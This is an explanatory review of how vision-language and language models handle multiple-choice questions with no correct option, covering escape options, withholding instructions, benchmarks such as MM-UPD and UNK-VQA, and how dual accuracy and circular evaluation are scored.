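# "None of the above" options and withholding instructions for vision-language models

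## Multiple-choice questions about images that have no right answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Researchers often test VLMs with multiple-choice questions because lettered answers are easy to mark. The model receives a picture, a question about it and a short list of options, and scores a point for picking the right letter. This format assumes that one of the options is right, which can be false outside a test. For example, a sorting system may meet an object that fits none of its categories, or a user may attach the wrong photograph. The model should then abstain, which means declining to choose an answer because the evidence or the options do not support one, but many VLMs still pick a letter.

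A developer can try to correct this through the prompt alone, by adding an escape option or a withholding instruction. An escape option is an extra choice, such as "None of the above", that lets the model reject the others. A withholding instruction is a sentence that states when the model should not answer. Either addition can also lead a model to reject questions that do have a right answer on the list.

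### Why a model picks a letter anyway

A VLM turns the image into a series of numerical vectors and passes them to a language model together with the text. The language model then generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, favouring tokens that training has made probable at that point. After a question and a list of lettered options, a letter is a very probable continuation, even if none of the options is good. If the options under a picture of a rainy street are "sunny", "windy" and "snowy", one of the three letters will still be more probable than the other two. To abstain, the model has to produce a different kind of reply without any cue for it in the prompt.

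Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, ran the first systematic tests of this behaviour in VLMs. When the prompt demanded a letter, one of the models they tested, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, correctly answered 74.4% of standard questions, which fit their image and have the right answer among their options. The base prompt holds only the question and its original options. Under that prompt, the same model succeeded on both a standard question and a copy with the right option deleted in 0.6% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5 is long out of date, but the causes of its behaviour are not unique to it.

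One such pressure is that standard training and evaluation reward producing an answer, as Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. No*. If a test gives no points for a blank, a guess among three options has a one-in-three chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. Gaps in the training data may add to this. Miyai and colleagues suspected that the multiple-choice training questions for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, included none whose answer was "None of the above". This remains a guess because the developers had not published the training recipe. The wording of the prompt matters too. The LLaVA evaluation code adds the request "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly", which improved results on standard questions but, in preliminary trials, made them significantly worse on unanswerable ones.

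Miyai and colleagues also cite evidence that text-only language models may choose the least incorrect option without finding any option distinctly correct. A high score on an ordinary test therefore doesn't show whether a model recognised the right answer or merely ranked it above three worse ones. On an unanswerable question, a model may pick an option because it failed to see what is in the picture or because it was following the format, as a student will tick the nearest box, knowing it to be wrong, when an exam has no room for comments. Miyai and colleagues' claim that a model which picks an option on such a question cannot have truly understood it therefore seems too strong. Changing the prompt is much more likely to correct errors caused by following the format than errors caused by misreading the picture.

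### Three kinds of unanswerable question

Here, an unanswerable question is a multiple-choice question in which none of the substantive options is right. Miyai and colleagues distinguish three kinds by where the flaw lies. Their running example starts from an answerable question, "What kind of weather is depicted in the picture?", asked about an image of rain with the options sunny, rainy, windy and snowy.

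Removing "rainy" from the options creates an absent-answer question (AAD, for "absent answer detection"). The question still fits the image and the three remaining options are all kinds of weather, so the model can discover the flaw only by checking every option against the image and finding that none matches. This requires accurate perception and a fairly strict standard for what counts as a match, since a still photograph of rain seldom rules out wind.

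In an incompatible answer set (IASD), the image and the question are the original ones, but the options are now "Father and daughter", "Mother and son", "Brother and sister" and "Husband and wife". The model need only check the options against the question, which it could do without seeing the image, because the question asks about the weather and the options are all family relationships. Miyai and colleagues value this kind of question as a test of the basic ability to withhold an answer, since the result does not depend on how finely the options divide the possibilities.

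An incompatible image and question (IVQD) item keeps the question and all four weather options but replaces the picture with one to which the question does not apply, such as a page of printed text. The options still suit the question, so the model must check the question against the image. Because the question has no answer for that image, a model replying in free text could not supply one either. With an absent answer or an incompatible answer set, it could reply "rainy", which is correct but missing from the list.

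The claim that these three checks are separate is partly empirical, and Miyai and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT on standard questions plus unanswerable questions of a single kind. They then measured how often the model correctly abstained on each of the three kinds.

| Unanswerable questions in the training data | Abstains on AAD | Abstains on IASD | Abstains on IVQD |
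|---|---|---|---|
| AAD only | 73.9% | 96.4% | 63.8% |
| IASD only | 46.7% | 96.1% | 32.0% |
| IVQD only | 55.8% | 94.7% | 95.8% |

Training on either missing answers or mismatched images was enough to teach the model to reject irrelevant options. Training on irrelevant options taught it much less about the other two kinds of question, and training on one of those two did not substitute for training on the other. Questions with a missing answer remained the hardest of the three kinds, even after the model was trained on them.

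More recently, Hasanov and colleagues also found absent-answer questions the hardest. An unmodified LLaVA-1.6 model from early 2024, with 7 billion parameters, correctly abstained on 32.3% of them, against 65.3% of questions with incompatible answer sets and 78.1% of those with incompatible images. They also found that patterns of activity inside the model that accompany abstention separated answerable from unanswerable questions best when something was incompatible and worst when the answer was merely absent. The researchers' explanation is that an absent-answer question still implies a plausible answer, so the task is closer to "option-set verification" than to noticing that a question makes no sense.

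### Cases near the boundary

The definitions assume that someone can tell for certain that no option is right, which is often impossible. For example, one question asks what relationship the people in a picture might have, and the right option is "Friends". If that option is deleted, "Colleagues" remains on the list. A photograph of people enjoying each other's company will rarely show which they are, so a model that picks "Colleagues" has made no clear mistake. Miyai and colleagues removed such questions by hand. The same problem can arise by chance when the options are supposed to be irrelevant to the question. When the researchers assigned option lists at random, a question asking for the best caption for a picture of a person holding a bouquet received the option "Happiness", which is an acceptable caption.

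Some of the source questions asked the model to compare attributes of objects and offered the choice "Can't judge". This can mean that the image lacks the necessary information, which is a claim about the image that may be true or false. It can also mean that no judgement is possible because all the options are wrong, in which case the question already includes an unintended escape option. Miyai and colleagues reworded the choice to refer explicitly to a lack of information in the image. They had to delete it from questions with mismatched images, because there it would be a correct answer.

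Questions about number, such as "How many dogs are in this picture?", apply to every image because the answer can be none, unlike "What color is the car?", which has no answer if there is no car. Questions about an image's mood, its style or what will happen next are similarly hard to mismatch, and Miyai and colleagues excluded them from the IVQD set. They also excluded "What's the profession of the people in this picture?" because even a picture without people might suggest a photographer. That reasoning is strained, but such cautious filtering leaves mismatches that few people would dispute. The set therefore provides little information about doubtful mismatches.

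### How researchers built the test sets

Miyai and colleagues adapted their benchmark, MM-UPD, from MMBench, an older set of multiple-choice questions sorted by the ability each requires, such as recognising a scene or predicting what happens next. They had considered starting from MMMU, a much harder test, but models at the time answered so few of its standard questions correctly that failures to abstain would have been difficult to interpret. They released a preprint in March 2024 and published the work, with results for newer models, at the ACL conference in Vienna in July 2025.

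They first discarded questions that can be answered without the image. They gave GPT-4 the text alone and removed the questions it answered correctly, asking each one several times with the options in rotated order so that a lucky guess would not count. They found the rest by hand. These two checks removed 13% of the original questions. They also dropped the questions on image quality, which either had too few options or were too hard even in their standard form, and deleted the few existing "none of these"-type options.

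From the remainder they made three sets:

- For absent answers they deleted the right option from each question. They left out questions with only two options, which would have shrunk to one, and questions whose right answer was a combination such as "all of these options are correct". This produced 820 questions.
- For incompatible answer sets they shuffled the option lists among the questions, which produced 919.
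- For incompatible images they kept only questions specific enough to fail on most pictures and shuffled the images among them, which produced 356.

People then checked each set for accidental matches. Each of the 2,095 questions is paired with a standard version that has the proper image and options, so a model cannot do well by abstaining from every question. The first two sets cover 18 abilities, while the IVQD set covers only 12. Of the 356 IVQD questions, 68 ask the model to recognize celebrities, so the overall score on that set gives a lot of weight to one fairly specialized skill.

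In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) had already noted that random shuffling usually produces mismatches that are easy to detect, because the new picture differs so much from the original. They took items from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, and altered each one as little as possible. They replaced a noun with a similar one ("bridge" with "tunnel"), negated the question, swapped the image for a similar one without the relevant objects, blacked out the object in question, or covered it with another patch of the same picture. They excluded yes-or-no questions because negating one only reverses its answer.

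Changes this small do not always make a question unanswerable, so Guo and colleagues had more than 4,000 crowd workers judge the items, with at least three workers per item and the majority deciding. The resulting dataset has about 10,000 answerable and unanswerable items, split into 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Workers who judged a question unanswerable also gave a reason: it was unclear, it required higher-level knowledge, the image lacked something important, or several answers were possible. The reasons about higher-level knowledge and several possible answers do not match any of the three kinds in MM-UPD. UNK-VQA therefore covers vaguer and perhaps more lifelike failures, but its labels depend on a majority vote. Hasanov and colleagues used it as a multiple-choice test with an explicit "Unanswerable" option for the model to select.

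### Abstention, refusal and training-free remedies

Chatbots also decline to answer when a request is harmful. A model that won't explain how to pick the lock in a photograph may have all the evidence it needs. Hasanov and colleagues distinguish this safety refusal from abstention, which is caused by a lack of evidence. Experiments have to separate the two as well. Google's Gemini Pro came with a filter that blocked some outputs as harmful, and Miyai and colleagues turned it down because they found the blocks irrelevant to whether a question was answerable. The two behaviours may still share a source in training. Miyai and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that GPT-4V abstained more readily than most of its contemporaries because OpenAI had evaluated its refusals for safety.

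In a third case, the question is sound but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, as when it cannot recognise an actor whose name is among the options. Miyai and colleagues confine their benchmark to flaws in the question itself, and they score withholding an answer here as an error. This error is usually called over-abstention, which means abstaining on a question whose options include the right answer. A user might well prefer an admission of ignorance to a bad guess, but a benchmark of this design gives no credit for it.

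A training-free remedy leaves the model's weights, the numerical values set by training, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as when Miyai and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT on about 10,000 example questions. The steering method of Hasanov and colleagues is training-free, but it alters the model's internal activity while the model processes the prompt, which requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples. An escape option or a withholding instruction requires only control over the text of the prompt, so a developer can use either with a commercial model available only over the internet. Because the developer doesn't know beforehand which questions are flawed, the remedy has to be attached to all of them. Miyai and colleagues therefore added the same options and instructions to the standard questions.

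## How correct withholding and its cost are scored

Researchers measure a remedy's effect on standard and unanswerable questions separately. Standard accuracy (S) is the percentage of standard questions the model answers correctly. Unanswerable accuracy (U) is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. Either figure is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A model that always abstains has S = 0 and U = 100, while a model that never abstains might have S = 80 and U = 0.

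Two combined scores penalise this. Dual accuracy (D), which Miyai and colleagues use as their main measure, is the percentage of pairs in which the model gets both the standard question and its unanswerable twin right. The harmonic mean, which Hasanov and colleagues use for UNK-VQA, is 2SU/(S + U), and it stays low unless S and U are both reasonably high. When Hasanov and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.6 to reply "unanswerable" if the image did not support an answer, U rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but S fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. The ordinary average would have risen from about 35 to about 50, whereas the harmonic mean fell from 35.2 to 11.5.

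D and the harmonic mean are both 0 for the model that always abstains and for the one that never does, but if one question in a hundred is unanswerable, the first handles 1% of questions correctly and the second 79.2%. If a share p of the questions is unanswerable, a model handles (1 − p)S + pU per cent of them correctly. If all errors are equally serious, a remedy that lowers S from 80 to 75 and raises U from 20 to 60 does more good than harm only when more than one question in nine is unanswerable. A developer can't make this calculation from D or the harmonic mean alone.

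S also cannot be used as a substitute for U. In 2024, Miyai and colleagues tested seven models and found that those with higher standard accuracy also tended to abstain better under the base prompt. In 2025, with 22 models, the correlation between standard accuracy and abstention was weak under every prompt, at about 0.4 or less.

### The limits on dual accuracy

If all three scores come from the same pairs and the same marking rule, S and U restrict the values that D can take. Every pair that counts towards D also counts towards S and towards U, so D cannot exceed the smaller of them. For the lower limit, consider the failures. The model fails the standard question in 100 − S per cent of pairs and the unanswerable one in 100 − U per cent. D is lowest when these failures fall on different pairs, which leaves 100 − (100 − S) − (100 − U) = S + U − 100. Since D cannot be negative, the limits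 are:

max(0, S + U − 100) ≤ D ≤ min(S, U)

With S = 75 and U = 60, the model fails 25 standard and 40 unanswerable questions in every 100 pairs. If no pair contains both failures, 65 pairs fail and D is 35. If the model also fails the unanswerable question in all 25 pairs where it fails the standard one, only 40 pairs fail and D is 60. If the two kinds of failure are independent, D is 45.

The harmonic mean does not measure this overlap. Suppose a model abstains on every question about certain topics, which make up 40% of the pairs, and otherwise picks an option, choosing the correct one where it exists. Its S is 60 and its U is 40, so its harmonic mean is 48. Only the paired score, D, shows that the model cannot tell an answerable question from its unanswerable twin. D is 0 because the model treats both halves of every pair alike.

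The limits also help in interpreting published results. Miyai and colleagues tested GPT-4o with self-reflection, in which the model judges its own answers and the researchers withdraw any it judges false. On questions with incompatible images, S was 61.8%, U was 96.1% and D was 57.9%, exactly the lower limit, so no pair failed on both halves. This is weak evidence about GPT-4o's judgement, however, because with U so high D could only lie between 57.9% and 61.8%.

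Some of Hasanov and colleagues' results fall outside the limits that S and U place on D. For the unmodified LLaVA-1.6 on incompatible answer sets, they report S = 78.8%, U = 65.3% and D = 37.2%, but S and U imply a D of at least 44.1%. The three figures therefore cannot all come from the same pairs and the same scoring rule. Perhaps S and U count single attempts while D requires success under every ordering of the options, but they describe no such difference in their protocol. Comparing methods on any one of these scores may still be sound, but combining the scores or comparing them with Miyai and colleagues' figures would be unsafe.

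Miyai and colleagues also compare D with "Original Standard" accuracy, which they measure with a prompt that requires a letter-only answer. They call this the upper bound of D, but it is not a strict limit because it comes from a different prompt. On questions adapted from the harder MMMU test, GPT-4o scored 27.5% with the letter-only prompt and 42.9% on standard questions with the base prompt, which let it reason at length before answering.

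They use the same baseline in another score, OC-Dual, to allow for differences in basic ability. OC-Dual is calculated only on the questions that a model gets right with the letter-only prompt, and is the share of these on which the model also succeeds on both halves of the pair. A model that gets 80 questions right with that prompt and succeeds on both halves for 40 of them scores 50%. In their tests, OC-Dual correlated very strongly with D, which they attribute to the models' similar accuracy with the letter-only prompt.

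### Circular evaluation

Miyai and colleagues score models by circular evaluation, a procedure from MMBench that they also used when screening questions with GPT-4. Each option moves to a different letter on each pass, and a model earns the point only if it succeeds in every pass, so favouring the letter B, for example, does not help. A model guessing at random among four options would pass all four rotations on average once in 256 questions.

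The number of passes affects the score. If a model is right 90% of the time in independent passes, it gets all four passes right 65.6% of the time (0.9 to the fourth power) and all five right 59.0% of the time. If adding an escape option to a four-option question also adds a fifth rotation, standard accuracy could drop by 6.6 points even though the model does just as well on each prompt.

Errors are correlated across rotations, since a blurred photograph is blurred in every one. If a model is right 90% of the time and all its errors fall on the same questions, it passes 90% of questions however many rotations there are. If its errors are spread over as many questions as possible, it passes 60% with four rotations and 50% with five. Adding a fifth rotation could therefore lower the score by anywhere from zero to 10 points, compared with 6.6 points if errors were independent.

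It is unclear whether MM-UPD's escape option adds a rotation. The papers describe the choices as "circularly shifted" but do not specify whether the escape option shifts too. The instructions in the code repository released by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain how to run the standard and unanswerable questions separately and score the two result files together, but they do not give the number of passes. A small drop in standard accuracy after adding an escape option may therefore come partly from an extra rotation making the test stricter. A withholding instruction avoids this problem because it leaves the list of options unchanged.

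Always putting the escape option last would avoid the extra pass, but a model that tends to choose the last letter would appear to abstain. Hasanov and colleagues put "Unanswerable" at a random position among the four options in their UNK-VQA test.

Deleting the right answer instead makes scoring less strict, because it leaves fewer rotations. Under the base prompt, a standard question with four options has four rotations, while its absent-answer twin has three. If each rotation gets one pass, a model that succeeds on 90% of independent passes would score 65.6% on the standard questions and 72.9% on the twins.

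### Matching replies to options

A model that is free to write sentences may not give a letter, so researchers need a rule for turning its reply into a choice. Miyai and colleagues first apply a simple pattern, which counts a reply as choosing A if it is a bare "A" or an "A" followed by text that mentions no other option. They simplified MMBench's matching rules because the original rules would have assigned some refusals to one of the ordinary options.

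Replies that do not fit the pattern go to another language model, the judge, which in 2024 was gpt-3.5-turbo. The judge receives the question, the options and the reply, but not the image, and returns the letter of the option closest in meaning to the reply, or H if none is close. The researchers added an entry to the judge's list for abstentions such as "None of the above" and "I cannot answer". For absent answers and incompatible answer sets, they also added the missing right answer and counted either entry as correct. A model that replies "rainy" when that is the right answer but not among the options it was given therefore succeeds, even if it never mentions that the options are wrong.

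This is a generous definition of withholding. In one example from 2025, the image showed tennis and the options were running, football and basketball. GPT-4o replied that none of the options was correct and then named tennis. The open models LLaVA-NeXT-34B and InternVL2-40B only described the object as a tennis racket used for playing tennis. Miyai and colleagues counted both kinds of reply as correct but considered GPT-4o's better. "Tennis" may be the most useful answer for a person reading the reply, but it is neither a listed option nor a clear refusal, so it doesn't suit software that expects one or the other.

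To check the judge, the researchers hand-marked samples of 100 replies from LLaVA-NeXT-34B and GPT-4V, using only replies that the pattern had failed to match. The judge's markings matched theirs on 94–98% of replies, depending on the type of question. That is high given that these were the harder replies, but small errors can accumulate under circular evaluation. If a judge has an independent 95% chance of marking each correct reply as correct, it will do so for four in a row only 81.5% of the time. The check also covered only two models, both among the best at abstaining.

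In 2025 Miyai and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-4o mini. Some of the dual accuracies they reported for the same models changed considerably under the base prompt, but hardly at all with an escape option:

| Model and type of question | Base prompt, 2024 | Base prompt, 2025 | Escape option, 2024 | Escape option, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, incompatible image | 18.8% | 37.6% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
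| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, incompatible answer set | 56.7% | 48.9% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4V, absent answer | 49.0% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The new judge is the most likely cause, because the escape-option prompt also required a bare letter, which the pattern can match without a judge. If so, the 2024 figure for Gemini Pro made the escape option look about twice as helpful as the 2025 figure does, with a gain of 38.5 points rather than 19.7.

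The demand for a letter also prevents the model from earning the point on an absent-answer question by naming the missing answer. It must select "None of the above" instead. A model that replied "rainy" under the base prompt and now picks "windy" loses the point, though it may understand the picture as well as before. MM-UPD's escape option therefore differs from the base prompt in both the list of options and the form of the reply. Its withholding instruction does not require a letter, so a model can still answer "rainy" and get the point. The letter requirement does not have this effect on questions with incompatible images.

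Hasanov and colleagues scored replies more strictly, with the judge switched off. They counted a reply as abstention only if it selected the abstention option or matched one of four fixed phrases, such as "I cannot answer". They counted ambiguous replies as failures to abstain. Under this rule, "rainy" gets no credit on an absent-answer question.

### Wrong choices and over-abstention

Standard accuracy counts abstentions and wrong choices alike as failures. Suppose that under the base prompt a model answers 80 of 100 standard questions correctly and 20 wrongly. After the developer adds a remedy, it answers 70 correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 18, so standard accuracy falls by ten points. If the only changes were from answering to abstaining, the model lost ten right answers but also replaced eight wrong answers with abstentions, which many users would prefer. Accuracy would also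 fall by ten points if the model chose ten more wrong options and never abstained, but then the remedy would only have made it worse at answering.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report wrong choices and over-abstention separately, and compare the same questions with and without the remedy. MM-UPD's judge already has a "no answer" option for standard questions, so the marking procedure can identify abstentions there. Circular evaluation complicates the count, because a question counts as a complete failure even if the model answers correctly in three of the four passes and abstains in the other. Counting the outcome of each pass would show how often this happens.

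## Adding a "none of the above" option

Miyai and colleagues added the escape option as the last lettered choice, so a question with four options gained an option E. The option read "None of the above" for absent answers and incompatible answer sets, and "The image and question are irrelevant." for incompatible images. They added the same option to the standard questions, so its presence did not indicate that a question was flawed.

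The option written for incompatible images describes the flaw, which makes the test easier than real use. A developer doesn't know in advance which kind of flaw a question will have, so they can't choose the matching option. They would have to list both options or use "None of the above" for mismatched images too, and the MM-UPD results don't cover either arrangement.

### How the option competes with the other letters

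Before it writes each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z_A is the score of the letter A, then

P(A) = exp(z_A) / Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Under greedy decoding, which Miyai and colleagues used for all but one of their models, the model writes the most probable token.

Take the picture of rain from which the option "rainy" is missing, and suppose that only the letters have any real chance of coming next. With invented scores, the probabilities might be:

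| Option | Score | Without option D | With option D | With 1 added to D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. sunny | 2.0 | 24.5% | 17.4% | 11.7% |
| B. windy | 3.0 | 66.5% | 47.4% | 31.7% |
| C. snowy | 1.0 | 9.0% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| D. None of the above | 2.5 | – | 28.7% | 52.3% |

Adding D lets the model abstain with a single letter instead of a different kind of reply, but the model still writes B. It chooses D only if D scores higher than A, B and C. (In a real model, the extra line of text would also shift those three scores.) The model may still misread the picture or accept a loose match, and so give a wrong option a high score. Or it may give D a low score whatever the other options are, for example because D was rarely the right answer in training.

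Hasanov and colleagues tested the change in the last column on a real model by adding a fixed number, tuned on separate data, to the logit of LLaVA-1.6's abstention option. On absent-answer questions, correct abstentions rose from 32.3% to 46.3% and standard accuracy fell from 81.1% to 77.9%, so the abstention option had apparently often scored just below a wrong one. On questions with incompatible images, however, correct abstentions fell from 78.1% to 59.3%. Raising the abstention option's score can't cause such a fall if the model simply picks the highest-scoring letter. Either the tuned number was negative for this set, or the change disturbed replies that the model would otherwise have given in words.

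### The 2024 results

Miyai and colleagues compared the base prompt with the escape option on seven models. Newer systems have since replaced all seven. The table gives the models' dual accuracies in per cent.

| Model | AAD, base | AAD, option | IASD, base | IASD, option | IVQD, base | IVQD, option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6 | 38.8 | 7.0 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 39.3 |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5 | 39.3 | 0.5 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
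| Qwen-VL-Chat | 17.8 | 17.2 | 24.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.7 | 40.1 | 32.2 | 48.6 | 18.8 | 57.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.3 | 18.2 | 31.4 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.2 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 22.6 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4V | 49.0 | 50.5 | 61.2 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 |

The score rose in 14 of the 21 comparisons. Models that almost never abstained under the base prompt, such as LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, gained the most. GPT-4V, which already abstained fairly often, changed little, and its small gain on absent answers becomes a 1.9-point loss if the base score comes from the 2025 marking instead of the 2024 one. The score fell in the other seven comparisons, by less than three points in five of them. The two large falls were both for LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

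Even where the option helped, scores on absent answers remained far below scores on standard questions. GPT-4V had the best score on absent answers with the option, 50.5%, but it answered 80.0% of the same standard questions correctly when told to reply with only a letter. It did poorly on questions that compare attributes, ask about natural or social relationships, or ask what an object is for.

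A model's ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of how it would respond to the option. The correlations of ordinary accuracy with unanswerable and dual accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.78 under the base prompt and from 0.12 to 0.72 with the option. Seven models are too few to conclude much from any single correlation, but the spread is consistent with the tendency to choose the option being partly separate from skill at reading images.

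### The fall in LLaVA-NeXT's scores

Miyai and colleagues found that the two LLaVA-NeXT models did not select "None of the above" when it was the right choice. They suspected, but did not test, that it was never the right answer in the training questions. If so, the models would have learnt to give it a low score.

The results for incompatible images partly support this conjecture. The option was worded differently for those images, and the 34-billion-parameter model lost only 2.8 points while the 13-billion-parameter one gained 8.1. If the training data included "None of the above" only as a wrong answer, the model could have learnt to avoid that phrase without learning to avoid an unusual sentence such as "The image and question are irrelevant." But mismatched images are also a different kind of problem, so the wording may not explain the difference in results. Testing the conjecture would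 require either the training data or two copies of a model, one trained with examples in which "None of the above" is right and one trained without them.

### The demand for a letter

The fall may also have another cause. Unlike the base prompt, the prompt with the escape option included the LLaVA sentence telling the model to answer with an option's letter. In preliminary trials, adding that sentence alone had worsened results on unanswerable questions, though Miyai and colleagues give no figures for the effect. The same sentence appears in the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe, so for the LLaVA models it may be a strong cue to pick one of the listed answers.

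The table therefore shows the joint effect of the option and the sentence. If the sentence alone would have lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score on absent answers from 53.2% to 10%, then the option raised it by 19.9 points, to 29.9%, even though the table shows a fall of 23.3 points. If the sentence alone would have lowered the score only to 50%, then the option caused most of the fall. This uncertainty matters less for LLaVA-1.5, because its base scores were so close to zero that the sentence could hardly lower them, and a sentence that discourages abstention can't by itself explain a gain of nearly 40 points.

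Separating the two effects takes four prompts, of which Miyai and colleagues report two in full:

| | No escape option | Escape option |
|---|---|---|
| No demand for a letter | Base prompt | No results |
| Demand for a letter | Standard accuracy only | Option prompt |

An experimenter would run all four prompts on the same standard and unanswerable questions and mark the answers by the same rule. Comparing the two prompts in each row would show what the option does with and without the demand. The option's effect might well differ between the two cases, because a model that must reply with a letter can abstain only if one of the letters stands for abstention. Another prompt with an obviously wrong fifth option would show how much of any change comes from the longer list, including the extra rotation under circular evaluation.

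### Newer models with the demand held constant

*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides part of this control. It removed the right answer from questions about videos and asked each question with and without "None of the above" as the last option. Both prompts gave the same instruction to answer with a letter. The table shows how often some of the models recognised that the answer was missing on two sets of video questions, Video-MME and EgoSchema.

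| Model | Question set | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | Video-MME | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Video-MME | 0.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Video-MME | 2.4% | 33.9% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | Video-MME | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | EgoSchema | 1.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | EgoSchema | 1.4% | 60.6% |

With the demand in place, the option helped every model that Wang and colleagues tested. This makes it more likely that the demand contributed to LLaVA-NeXT's fall, though the models and questions are different. They did not add the option to questions whose right answer was still listed, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models became better at distinguishing those questions from ones with no right answer listed.

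The rates were still low with the option. The altered Video-MME questions had four choices, so random guessing would select "None of the above" 25% of the time. Eight of the 11 models chose it less often than that. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and comparable figures for the leading 2026 systems don't seem to be available.

Wang and colleagues also found that six models usually assigned a probability near zero to "none of the above" and a high probability to the wrong option they chose. The models were about as confident in their choice as when the right answer was listed. For most of these questions, then, a small increase in the probability of "none of the above" would not have changed the model's answer.

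The odds that a model would choose "None of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher on questions it had answered correctly in their original form. For Qwen3-VL, the reported odds ratio and overall rates imply that it chose the option on about 23% of the questions it had answered correctly and about 5% of the others. So even when it had picked the right answer from the full list, it failed to notice that the answer was missing about three times in four. Some of those original answers will have been lucky guesses, but the model's 67.0% accuracy on the original questions is too high for guessing to explain most of them.

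The task was harder when the wrong options were closer in meaning to the removed answer. This was the case for questions that require reasoning about the order of events, where Qwen3-VL chose "None of the above" only 2.3% of the time. Giving the models more frames of the video raised their ordinary accuracy but made them choose the option less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that richer visual input gives a model more to match against the wrong options. But the difference was small in the one comparison that separated new visual content from a longer input. Gemma 3 12B chose the option 30.9% of the time with eight frames, 29.2% with 16 different frames, and 30.5% when the researchers padded the eight frames with copies of the last one.

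Asking Qwen3-VL to check each option step by step, instead of answering immediately with a letter, raised its rate from 17.4% to 48.2%. The new prompt also told the model to select "None of the above" if no other option was correct. It therefore combined an escape option with a withholding instruction, and the request for reasoning may not explain the whole increase.

Still images give similarly weak results when the options differ in fine details. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports a test on photographs of birds and dogs in which the fourth option, "None of the above", was always the only correct one. When the other options did not contain the names of the species or breeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" for 3.2% of the bird questions and 3.83% of the dog questions. InternVL2.5-8B chose it for 17.7% and 33.5%.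 The paper describes this as an almost complete failure, which is fair for the Qwen model but too strong for InternVL2.5-8B's result on dogs, since random choice would give 25%.

An escape option also keeps the multiple-choice format, which itself seems to discourage abstention. *VisionTrap* (2025) compares unanswerable questions about images with and without a list of options. Without the list, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 57.1% to 89.2% on one category of images and from 73.8% to 93.0% on another, and a LLaVA model went from answering every question to answering none. If the software doesn't need a letter as its answer, removing the list may therefore encourage abstention more than adding an option to it. But LLaVA's result suggests that a model can abstain more without judging the questions any better.

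### The same failure without images

Models make the same mistake on questions without images, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 language models on MMLU, a collection of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models ranged from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. The prompts asked them to think step by step before giving a letter, so having to answer immediately can't have caused the failures here.

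The researchers needed questions that would have no right answer once the listed one was removed. If "a fetus" is removed from a question about stages of development, for example, "an embryo" becomes a tempting substitute. They had GPT-4o screen the questions against a set of criteria and compared its judgements with human ones on a sample of 200. They report 72.4% agreement and a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. Kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the 72.4% is right, a fair number of doubtful questions may have stayed in the test.

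Each remaining question then appeared in three versions. The first was the original. In the second, "None of the above" replaced the right answer and became the correct choice. In the third, it replaced a wrong option, and the original answer remained correct.

| Model | Original question | "None of the above" is right | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
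| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 59.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.5% | 11.6% | 30.9% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

Tam and colleagues summarise the effect as a drop of 30–50% regardless of model size, but losses in their detailed results ranged from 16 percentage points for a small DeepSeek model to 60 for Claude 3 Haiku. Models lost an average of 38.8 points when "none of the above" was the right answer. On average, then, they got at least 38.8% of all questions right in the original version but wrong in this one, which is hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

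Tam and colleagues compared how well models recognise a right answer with how well they recognise that there is none. Unlike Miyai and colleagues, they did not also ask the unanswerable questions without a "none of the above" option, so these losses don't show whether adding the option makes models better or worse at such questions. A model that chooses it 35% of the time may still do much better than it would if offered only three wrong answers.

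The loss was larger in business ethics than in mathematics, though the paper's figures disagree. Its abstract gives a drop of 48.1% for business ethics and 14.6% for mathematical reasoning, while its analysis by subject gives 66.3% for business ethics and 18% for college mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem first and then see that it isn't listed, whereas in business ethics it has to weigh the options against one another. Another possibility is that the remaining options in ethics are more often defensible, in which case some of the "errors" would be reasonable answers.

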